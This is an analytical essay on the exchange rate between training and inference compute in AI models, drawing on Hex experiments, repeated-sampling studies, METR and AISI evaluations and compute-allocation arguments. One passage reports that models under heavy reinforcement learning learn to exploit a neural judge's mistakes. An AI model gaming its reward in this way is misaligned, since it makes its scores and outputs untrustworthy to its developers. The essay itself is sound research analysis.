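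In this view, much of the value of an expensive reasoning model comes from the data it produces for training the next one. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. The essay also describes how such data could help with pretraining, where good text is especially scarce. Reasoning models could write proofs and programs, a checker could discard the faulty ones, and the rest could be added to a new base model's training data.

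The calculation holds only if training on solved problems helps with new problems of the same kind, since customers rarely ask exactly the same hard question twice. Such training did help in Go and Hex, and DeepSeek's distilled models also did well on exam questions. But a student model that catches up with its teacher is weaker evidence than one that surpasses its teacher and then trains the next model, which is the process that made AlphaGo Zero so strong.

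Ord became more doubtful that language models could repeat this. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* said in February 2025 that it was unclear whether many rounds would work. The October version adds that readers should be cautious because no AI company is known to have succeeded. It also seems too strong to say that reasoning models exist mainly to produce data. Anthropic's revenue shows that serving customers is a substantial use too, and the same model can do both.

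### What limits the loop

The loop needs a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones. A game of Go always has a winner, however badly both sides play. An AIME question has a numerical answer, and a developer can run a program against tests. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because models under heavy RL learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. For general requests, where it had no better option, it used such judges only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, editing them heavily and keeping the best, but someone or something still has to decide which are best.

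Gains can also level off. Anthony and colleagues point out that progress in each round depends on how far the search outperforms the network and how much of that advantage the network can learn. AlphaGo Zero stopped improving when its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. R1 shows signs of levelling off after far fewer rounds. It scored 74.0 percent on the AIME after its first RL stage, 78.1 percent after training on its own selected answers, and 79.8 percent after the final stage. R1-Zero had already reached 77.9 percent with RL alone. The later stages improved R1's programming and instruction following more than its AIME score, partly because DeepSeek added other data.

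Some problems probably require written intermediate steps, so it may also be impossible to compress the search for their solutions into a single forward pass. Training can teach a model to take better steps, but the model still has to write them out at run time.

Outsiders can't see how far companies have taken the loop. A company could put a model through many rounds internally and release only a small distilled version, or nothing. Ord notes that the AI Act's oversight applies only once a company places a model on the EU market, even if its training passed the compute threshold long before. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, companies would have to record whether each batch of inference feeds into training, and outside auditors would check the records.

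## How far inference compute can replace training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with a tenth of the usual compute and lets it write more tokens to compensate. If enough tokens could always make up for the lost training, the model's ability would come mainly from search, and its weights would only need to be good enough to start that search. If extra tokens made up for almost none of it, the ability would come from the weights. Researchers have measured this tradeoff since 2021, first in a board game and then in language models.

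Two numbers describe it. The exchange rate, e, says how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute make up for one order of magnitude less training compute at equal performance. At e = 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times as much inference, and at e = 2 it needs a hundred times as much. The span says how far the trade goes before more inference stops helping. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of both kinds of compute,

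score = constant + a × log₁₀(training) + b × log₁₀(inference)

then e is simply a ÷ b. Ord's slopes from the o1 charts, about 15 points for RL and 30 for inference, give a rate of 0.5 for RL compute alone. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that the returns to RL might be higher, which would raise that rate.

### Hex and the first estimates

The cleanest measurement comes from the board game Hex. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards of 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and all searched 64 positions per move during training. Jones then let players on the largest board search anywhere from 1 to 512 positions per move. A player trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the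 same strength, so e was log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18. The trade ended at one position per move, the smallest possible search.

Jones had expected to need much less compute at run time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Run-time compute is much smaller in absolute terms. Training the largest networks took up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while searching 64 positions with one of them takes about 10⁹ FLOP by the 2N rule. Cutting training tenfold and making up for it with more search would save 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and add about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to each move, so it would reduce total compute for anyone who planned to play fewer than about 6 million moves. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

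Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended this experiment and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on how well the program already plays. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute took 1.6 orders of magnitude of search compute among weak players, but only about 0.7 among strong ones, where 1.1 orders of search replaced 1.6 of training. Larger networks alone couldn't get closer than roughly 500 Elo points below perfect play, a level at which a player scores about 5 percent against a perfect opponent, and improving further required more search.

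They also estimated the span for other techniques, counting only the range in which one order of magnitude of one kind of compute costs less than six of the other:

| Technique | Compute it saves | Span in training (orders of magnitude) | Span in inference (orders of magnitude) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a smaller model on more text | Inference | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning (removing the least important weights and retraining) | Inference | about 1 | about 1 |
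| Tree search in Hex | Training | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Many attempts, checking only a few | Training | 1 | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, checking all of them | Training | 3 | 6 |

For most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. Combining techniques might save two or three orders of training compute, but no more, because many of the techniques work in similar ways and interfere with each other. The six orders in the last row apply to tasks such as programming and formal proofs, where checking an answer takes almost no compute. They had little confidence in that figure. It comes from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and on an easier mathematics test the gains from more attempts ran out.

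They wrote this in 2023, before reasoning models existed, and found too little data to estimate a span for chain of thought at all.

### Small models with many attempts

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of compute directly on 500 problems from the MATH set. A version of Google's PaLM 2 used extra inference compute either to revise its answer several times or to search through solution steps that a second model scored. It was compared with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, the same amount of training text and one attempt per problem.

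Both sides had the same total budget for training and inference. The larger model takes M = 14 times as much compute both to train and to run. If the small model spends the whole difference at run time, its inference compute can grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its life, divided by the number it trained on. Snell and colleagues tried R = 0.16, 0.79 and 22, which let the small model use 258, 63 and 16 times its normal inference compute.

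With few users (R below 1), the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems. With many users, or on the hardest problems, the larger model was generally the better use of compute. With many users, the small model did worse because the compute saved in training was spread over so many answers. On the hardest fifth of the problems, which the small model almost never solved in 2,048 attempts, extra inference compute helped very little, however much was available. Only the result on the hardest problems bears on where capabilities come from. The comparison also somewhat favors the small model, because it leaves out the compute for those 2,048 attempts per problem, which were used to sort the problems by difficulty and choose the best method for each level.

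*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest approach, letting models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the coverage of the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. Each bug comes with tests that can identify a working fix, so a user could get most of this gain.

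Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and models from the same family produced S-shaped curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. On a logarithmic scale, a sideways shift means that the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the better model's attempts to reach any given level of coverage. This is the pattern we would see if training and inference compute had a constant exchange rate.

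But inference compute can't replace training compute when a model has too little ability at the task to begin with. Eight Pythia models, which probably saw little program code in training, solved none of the programming competition problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem. The effect is milder in Llama 3. With equal inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, competition mathematics and formal proofs, but the larger model nearly always did better on CodeContests.

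High coverage is also useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. On MATH, Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.44 percent with 10,000, using a hundred times as much compute. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

Newer models still have this problem. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents arrange scattered information into a hierarchy. In an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, combining three runs changed the average score by −0.2 points with consensus and +0.5 points with majority vote, while using three times as many tokens. Picking the best of the three runs added 4.5 points, but this required the reference answer, which a user wouldn't normally have.

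### Reasoning models

Reasoning models can use extra compute on one long chain of thought instead of many separate attempts. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured the FLOP per question for 19 open models on five tests. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute before levelling off. This happened below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on the two easier mathematics sets and at considerably higher compute on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by writing longer chains, while using less compute in total.

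This evidence for replacement is weaker than it looks, because the 19 models differ in age and in how much reasoning training they had, so some of the small models' success comes from better training. Token counts are also hard to interpret as a measure of effort. Prucs and colleagues found that nearly all the models used more compute on the questions they got wrong, so a long chain of reasoning often means the question was hard.

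The largest comparison across levels of training compute is Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI (August 2026). MIRI has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit developers might try to get around by running smaller models for longer. To test whether this would work, Ruiloba Portilla combined Artificial Analysis's test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, sorted the models into training-compute bands half an order of magnitude wide, and averaged the ten best scores in each band at each level of token use.

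Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. In every half-year group of releases, scores levelled off as token use grew, though later models generally peaked at higher token counts. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

The post gives this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute, but its own counts give 1.16 (1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, and log₁₀ 14.4 is 1.16). This is almost the same as the 1.18 that Jones found in Hex. The agreement may be a coincidence, since 1.16 comes from one score on one test, and the models in the two bands differ in much more than training compute. Some in the lower band may score as well as they do because they were distilled from much larger models.

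Tokens are also not FLOP. A model with less training compute is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes less arithmetic, and a rate in tokens overstates what the replacement costs. How much it overstates depends on what the developer shrinks:

| What a tenfold cut in training compute shrinks | FLOP per token | e in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the training text | unchanged | 1.16 |
| Model size and text in equal proportion | 3.2 times lower | 0.66 |
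| Only the model size | 10 times lower | 0.16 |

The middle row follows the square-root rule, the most natural assumption, so about 0.66 is a reasonable corrected value. At that rate, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs four to five times as much inference compute to perform equally well.

The uncorrected rate makes it look easy to replace one order of magnitude of training compute with inference compute. If that rate held over three orders of magnitude, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. But the curves level off, and no amount of extra inference compute raises the weaker model's performance above its plateau.

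Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a closer comparison because they came out on the same day and have adjustable reasoning effort. Training the larger one took about nine times as much compute. It has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one has 21 billion, but both are mixture-of-experts models and use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion per token. Each token from the larger model therefore takes only about 40 percent more arithmetic, so when both models generate the same number of tokens, most of any advantage the larger one has must come from what it learned in training.

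The larger model scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla also compared how much each model gained from using more tokens. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase. On τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the larger one could already do well with few tokens. In general, the larger model gained more on the harder tests. Each model's gain was estimated from only two effort settings, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But on tests where the larger model gains more, increasing both models' tokens by the same proportion widens its lead.

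### Replacing size or replacing training

Extra attempts may replace the size of a model more readily than they replace its training. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how a developer should train a model that will make k attempts at every question. They added a term for attempts to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla:

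loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The developer has a fixed training budget of 6ND and a fixed inference budget of 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. Halving the model's size therefore doubles the number of attempts. Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The best model was much smaller than one with Chinchilla's proportions, and had far more training text per parameter. They then trained some models of this kind, which outperformed Chinchilla-style models on the same budgets.

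In this setup, a smaller model trains on more text with the same training compute, and repeated attempts make up for its size. A developer who expects to run a lot of search therefore has a reason to train on more text per parameter. But the tests were simple, and the formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes a checker that always picks out the correct attempt.

Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, reduced training compute by stopping training early. An early version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, used 92 percent less training compute and matched the finished model on a programming test when it had eight attempts per problem and the finished model had one. Training compute fell 13-fold and inference compute rose eightfold, a rate of about 0.8 orders of magnitude of added inference for each order of magnitude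 of training saved.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because later training did little to improve scores on these tests. Another model in the study, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, solved 8.5 percent of the same programming problems partway through training and 6.7 percent at the end. When further training adds so little, a small gain from another source can make up for skipping it. Given the same number of attempts, the finished TinyLlama still beat the early version.

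The saving also disappears with use. If stopping early leaves a fraction r of the training compute and multiplies the inference compute per answer by λ, the early version is cheaper overall only while

tokens served < 3(1 − r)D ÷ (λ − 1)

where the tokens are those that single attempts would have taken. For TinyLlama, with about 2 trillion training tokens, that limit is roughly 0.8 trillion. Amer and colleagues allow twice as much, because they count a training token as six times as expensive as an inference token, whereas 6N against 2N makes it three times.

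### Why the rate depends on the task and the checker

Errors compound over many steps, as in Byrnes's 20-step example, so inference compute is a poorer substitute for training compute on long problems. Suppose ten times as much training compute raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 50 to 80 percent, and a perfect checker looks only at the final answer. On a two-step problem, the stronger model succeeds 64 percent of the time, which the weaker one can match with three or four attempts. On a 20-step problem, the stronger model succeeds only about 1.2 percent of the time, but the weaker one needs about 12,000 attempts to match it. Replacing the tenfold increase in training compute therefore takes about 0.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute on the short problem and 4.1 on the long one.

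Extra attempts also help most on problems of intermediate difficulty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, one more attempt after k others raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^k, which is largest when p = 1 ÷ (k + 1). A tenth attempt therefore helps most on problems that the model solves one time in ten. It adds little on problems that the model has almost certainly solved already or will almost never solve. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) points out that search theory has long used this principle, while methods for dividing inference compute among questions usually give more to harder questions.

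Training changes this mixture of difficulties. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, worked out how in a model simple enough to solve exactly: a linear predictor, examples that vary in how noisy they are, and a perfect checker. After k attempts, the share of failures falls roughly as

failures ∝ k^(−b)

b is small for a poorly trained predictor, because many examples that aren't intrinsically hard are still hard for it. As training removes those errors, b grows to a limit that depends only on how many examples are intrinsically hard. Halving the failures takes four times as many attempts at b = 0.5, but only 26 percent more at b = 3. Levi concludes that a developer should put compute into training until b stops growing, and into more attempts after that. b also rose and then levelled off in a small language model trained on a larger model's solutions to school mathematics problems.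 It is unclear how far this pattern carries over to large models, since the hard examples might also become easier for a stronger model.

An imperfect checker limits how far inference compute can replace training compute. Suppose 1 percent of a model's attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer along with 5 percent of the wrong ones. It then accepts about five wrong answers for every correct one, so the first accepted answer is right only 17 percent of the time, however many attempts the model makes. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000, that rises to 99 percent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also finds that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, keeps rising with more attempts, while the success rate after checking flattens at a level that the checker's precision determines.

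More attempts can increase the error if the judge choosing among them is poor. In another solvable model, from *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) drew k answers from a linear predictor and let a judge favour those it scored highly. With a judge close to the truth, the error fell steadily as k grew. If the judge was perfect and always chose the top answer, the error eventually fell as 1/k². With a poor enough judge, the error fell at first and then rose, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the judge scores too highly. Halder and Pehlevan saw a similar turning point when Llama 3 8B answered school mathematics questions and a weaker language model judged the answers. In their theory, the advantage of inference over training also shrinks as the task gets harder.

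The exchange rate between inference compute and training compute depends on the task. For current models on tests they can partly solve, a rate near 1 over one or two orders of magnitude is a fair summary. With a proof checker, that range can be much wider. Extra tokens replace very little training compute when the model's chance of success is close to zero or when nobody can recognise the answer.

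### Why similar budgets say little about ability

A rate near 1, whatever its exact value, affects how companies should divide their compute. Ege Erdil worked out how in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models were then trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training used three times as much compute per token as inference, so training a model and running inference for a year took similar amounts of compute. Erdil asked whether that was a coincidence.

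If a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, its total is 101 units. At an exchange rate of 1, a tenfold increase in training compute offsets a tenfold cut in inference compute, so the company could spend 10 units on each and give users the same quality for 20 units. A company that spends 100 units on training and 1 on inference could save just as much by training less and running more inference.

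For other rates, let T be the compute for training and I the compute for all inference over the model's life. Cutting training by t orders of magnitude changes the total to

T × 10^(−t) + I × 10^(et)

If the company has already found the cheapest split, a small change in either direction can't lower this total, so its slope at t = 0 must be zero. That gives

T = eI

and training's best share of the total is e ÷ (1 + e). At e = 1.16, the share is 54 percent. At the FLOP-corrected 0.66, it is 40 percent, and this is the better figure because T and I are both in FLOP. For training to deserve ten times as much compute as inference, e would have to be 10, far from nearly all the measured rates.

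The result depends only on the rate at which training and inference compute trade off near the company's current position, so it holds even though the trade eventually runs out. It fails if the company has already reached that limit. A company that can't shrink its model further without losing quality may have to spend most of its compute on inference. Epoch AI also leaves out memory limits, falling chip prices and uncertainty about demand, any of which could shift the split. In the actual accounts, research compute exceeds inference compute but final training runs mostly don't, which is roughly what one would expect if the rule holds loosely.

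Erdil's derivation uses only the rate at which training compute and inference compute can replace each other, added up over all users. It doesn't depend on where the ability to solve a problem comes from. Suppose two companies each spend 10²⁶ FLOP on training and 10²⁶ on inference. One answers a trillion questions with 10¹⁴ FLOP each, enough for a 100-billion-parameter model to write 500 tokens. The other works on a thousand research problems with 10²³ FLOP each, enough for the same size of model to write 500 billion tokens per problem. Their budgets are identical, but the first company's model has almost no room to search for an answer, while the second's has a billion times as much compute per problem.

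## Whether longer runs mean more search or larger tasks

A model that writes 500 billion tokens on one research problem might be trying many routes to a short answer, or it might be doing a job that would take a team of people years. Both take a lot of inference compute, but only the first is a wide search for something the model can't find directly. In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued that people often mistake larger tasks for more search when token use grows.

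### Cost as a fraction of human cost

Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research) measures the size of a task by how long a person would take to do it. The cost of paying a person rises in proportion to that time. Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise roughly in proportion for short tasks, but much faster beyond some length. In fields where answers are easy to check, for example, eight times the compute might get a model through a task only twice as long. A more capable model costs a little less on short tasks, and its cost starts to rise faster only at a greater task length.

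Greenblatt therefore looks at the model's cost as a fraction of the human cost, and counts a gain as inference scaling only if that fraction rises. The following figures are invented and assume that a person earns $100 an hour:

| | Longest task it can do | Model's cost | Human cost | Fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 1 hour | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| New model A | 8 hours | $40 | $800 | 5% |
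| New model B | 8 hours | $400 | $800 | 50% |

Both new models handle tasks eight times as long as the old one did. A repeat of A's improvement would give a model that does 64 hours of work for $320. A repeat of B's would give one that costs $32,000 for the same work, which a person would do for $6,400. Gains like B's have to stop once the model costs as much as a person, while gains like A's can continue.

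Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 resembled A's. One likely exception is the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where key advances probably came from using much more inference compute relative to the human cost. The post's charts use made-up data, so these claims are conjectures rather than measured results.

The fraction is also an economic measure, and it can hide a change in how much the model computes:

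fraction = tokens per hour of human work × price per token ÷ hourly wage

If the price per token falls to a third and the model uses three times as many tokens for the same work, the fraction stays the same even though the model is searching more. Dollar costs show whether a gain is affordable, but to learn where an ability comes from, we also need the number of tokens, or better the FLOP, per hour of human work.

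Even if that number stays level, tokens alone can't explain success on larger tasks, because errors compound over many steps. To be as reliable on a task with eight times as many steps, a model must make about an eighth as many errors per step. Better training can lower the error rate, and so can checking work along the way, which takes more tokens per step.

Ord reasonably replies that the cost of running Model A still rises from $5 to $40 per task, and that the company pays this for every task but pays for training only once. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that scaling up RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass.

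Greenblatt's objection also leaves Ord's decomposition largely intact, because the decomposition compares scores at different token counts on a fixed set of questions. A competition problem is no larger for a reasoning model than for its predecessor, so a reasoning model that uses 30 times as many tokens is using them for the same work. That is inference scaling by Greenblatt's own definition, but it starts from a very low cost. At $10 per million tokens, a reasoning model's 10,000-token solution costs 10 cents, while a person who earns $150 an hour and takes five minutes costs $12.50. The model's cost can therefore rise 30-fold to 10 cents and still be less than 1 percent of the person's.

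### Seven benchmarks with large token budgets

If longer runs mostly meant more search, giving models more tokens for the same tasks should raise their scores a lot. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

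Each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five more times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary so it could keep working beyond its context length.

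The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget from the usual level to the tested one. The table uses the top of the range where the usual budget is a range. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
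| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

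McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. That conclusion fits SWE-Bench Pro better than TerminalBench, where the tested budget was only 37 percent larger than the usual one. TerminalBench scores were rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores, although such a small range is a weak basis for extrapolation. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show.

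McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

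The study also uses earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which the institute had always run with feedback. On a set of 71 tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On a single long exercise with 32 milestones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one.

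These curves overstate what an ordinary user would gain, because they count an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting more answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

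The same data can help to tell search from larger tasks. If a run is long because the model keeps guessing, dividing its tokens among ten independent attempts should do no harm. If it is long because the task has many steps that depend on each other, short attempts will run out of tokens before they finish. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, again counting success if any attempt was right:

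| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total budget at which ten become better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a long run is mostly many short attempts at an answer, so the gains from extra tokens come mainly from search. On the software and mathematics tasks, splitting the token budget across ten attempts helped only when each attempt still had about half a million tokens or more. Much of the length of these runs comes from work that can't be split up, as Greenblatt's argument would predict. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6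 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

More tokens also help only while a model has new ideas to try. Without feedback, 94 percent of FrontierMath attempts ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and 6 percent ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34 percent of attempts ran out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues then asked how newer models outperform older ones at equal budgets, using the five main benchmarks and the set of 71 cybersecurity tasks. They separated three kinds of improvement:

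- Reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, rose on all six benchmarks. On four of them, the gains were larger on harder tasks.
- Reliability, how often a model succeeds on the tasks within its reach, rose on every benchmark except HealthBench.
- Efficiency, how few output tokens it needs for those tasks, improved on four of the six. It showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

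Because the token budgets were equal, these gains are good evidence that the models themselves improved, through training or design. But the newer models often showed their advantage only with many tokens, especially on FrontierMath, so a test with a small budget would have missed part of it.

The study's FrontierMath set has only 12 problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. All the models used the same simple agent software, and a better setup might change where the curves level off. Models with equal token budgets can still differ in FLOP and cost, and the study doesn't report how long people would take on the tasks. It therefore supports the claim that models improved when token use was held equal, but it can't show whether their cost rose or fell as a fraction of human cost.

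### METR's tasks and what they cost

METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, does have human completion times for its tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs each model six times per task. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or models could do them in parallel. The time horizon therefore measures larger tasks in Greenblatt's sense.

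Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models could do tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Individual estimates can be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's older tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

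A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. If the cost of running a model on the longest tasks it can do also grew tenfold a year, it would stay the same fraction of the human cost. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's post suggests comparing the doubling time of inference costs with that of time horizons. But time horizons alone can't show whether longer runs mean more search or larger tasks, because METR gives models enough tokens for their success rate to level off and doesn't hold the cost fixed.

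Ord estimated some of the costs in an essay, in dollars per hour of human work. The table divides these estimates by $150 an hour, the wage METR assumes for skilled work of this kind, to express them as fractions of the human wage.

| Model | Task length | Cost per hour of human work | Cost of the task | Fraction of human cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | 9% |
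| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 | 80% |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | 233% |

For GPT-5, a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. Grok 4's hourly cost also rises, from $0.40 on the tasks where it is cheapest to $13 where its performance begins to level off. Ord is right that models become much more expensive near their limits. The human price is also for a finished job, whereas the model fails half the time at its horizon. A user who can recognise failures and try again pays, on average, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. METR (2026) includes this measure in a review of ways to compare models with people. At a 50 percent success rate, GPT-5's two-hour task would cost $480, or 160 percent of the human price.

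These figures also fit Greenblatt's picture, since Greenblatt expects costs to rise steeply near a model's limit. The argument depends on how that limit moves from one model to the next. GPT-5 came out four months after o3, and near their respective limits it did a longer task for less than half the money, and so at a lower fraction of human cost. This is only one pair of models, though, and costs near the limit are hard to estimate because a small gain there takes so many tokens. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, since its contractors know less about a task's background than an employee would. If so, the true fractions are higher than those in the table.

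The closest published measurement of successive models against human labour comes from another METR study, on a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which it makes as much progress as people would for the same money. Below that budget the agent makes more progress, and above it people do. Answers from two experienced contributors imply that each 1 percent gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, so METR put the human cost at about $2,500 per percent.

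In six agent runs that started from a record set in March 2026, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains vanished when METR remeasured their final programs. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, with expenditure horizons of up to about $3,000. At $2,500 per percent, $3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2 percent. The Decoder compares these sums with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest, and notes that METR hadn't tested newer models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

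Because both sides have the same budget at the expenditure horizon, this result compares models at 100 percent of human cost. Greater spending can't explain why GPT-5.5 succeeded where GPT-5 failed, since runs that cost more than $10,000 didn't help the older models. But the study covers only one problem with few runs, and its estimate of the human cost is rough. In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the cost went to experiments rather than tokens, so the study is a poor guide to how much inference compute the models needed.

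### The price of a fixed level of performance

Ord's argument is about the best models at launch, but the same performance soon gets cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In a summary titled *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question with o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

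The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. Part of the early fall may therefore come from lower profit margins rather than lower computing costs.

Token counts avoid that problem. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million to reach about the same score in December. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost almost three times as much. As with GPT-6 Astra, the higher price may reflect more computation per token. But GPT-5.2 still needed far fewer tokens for the same score, so the growth in token use must come from harder tasks, higher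 scores or users choosing longer runs.

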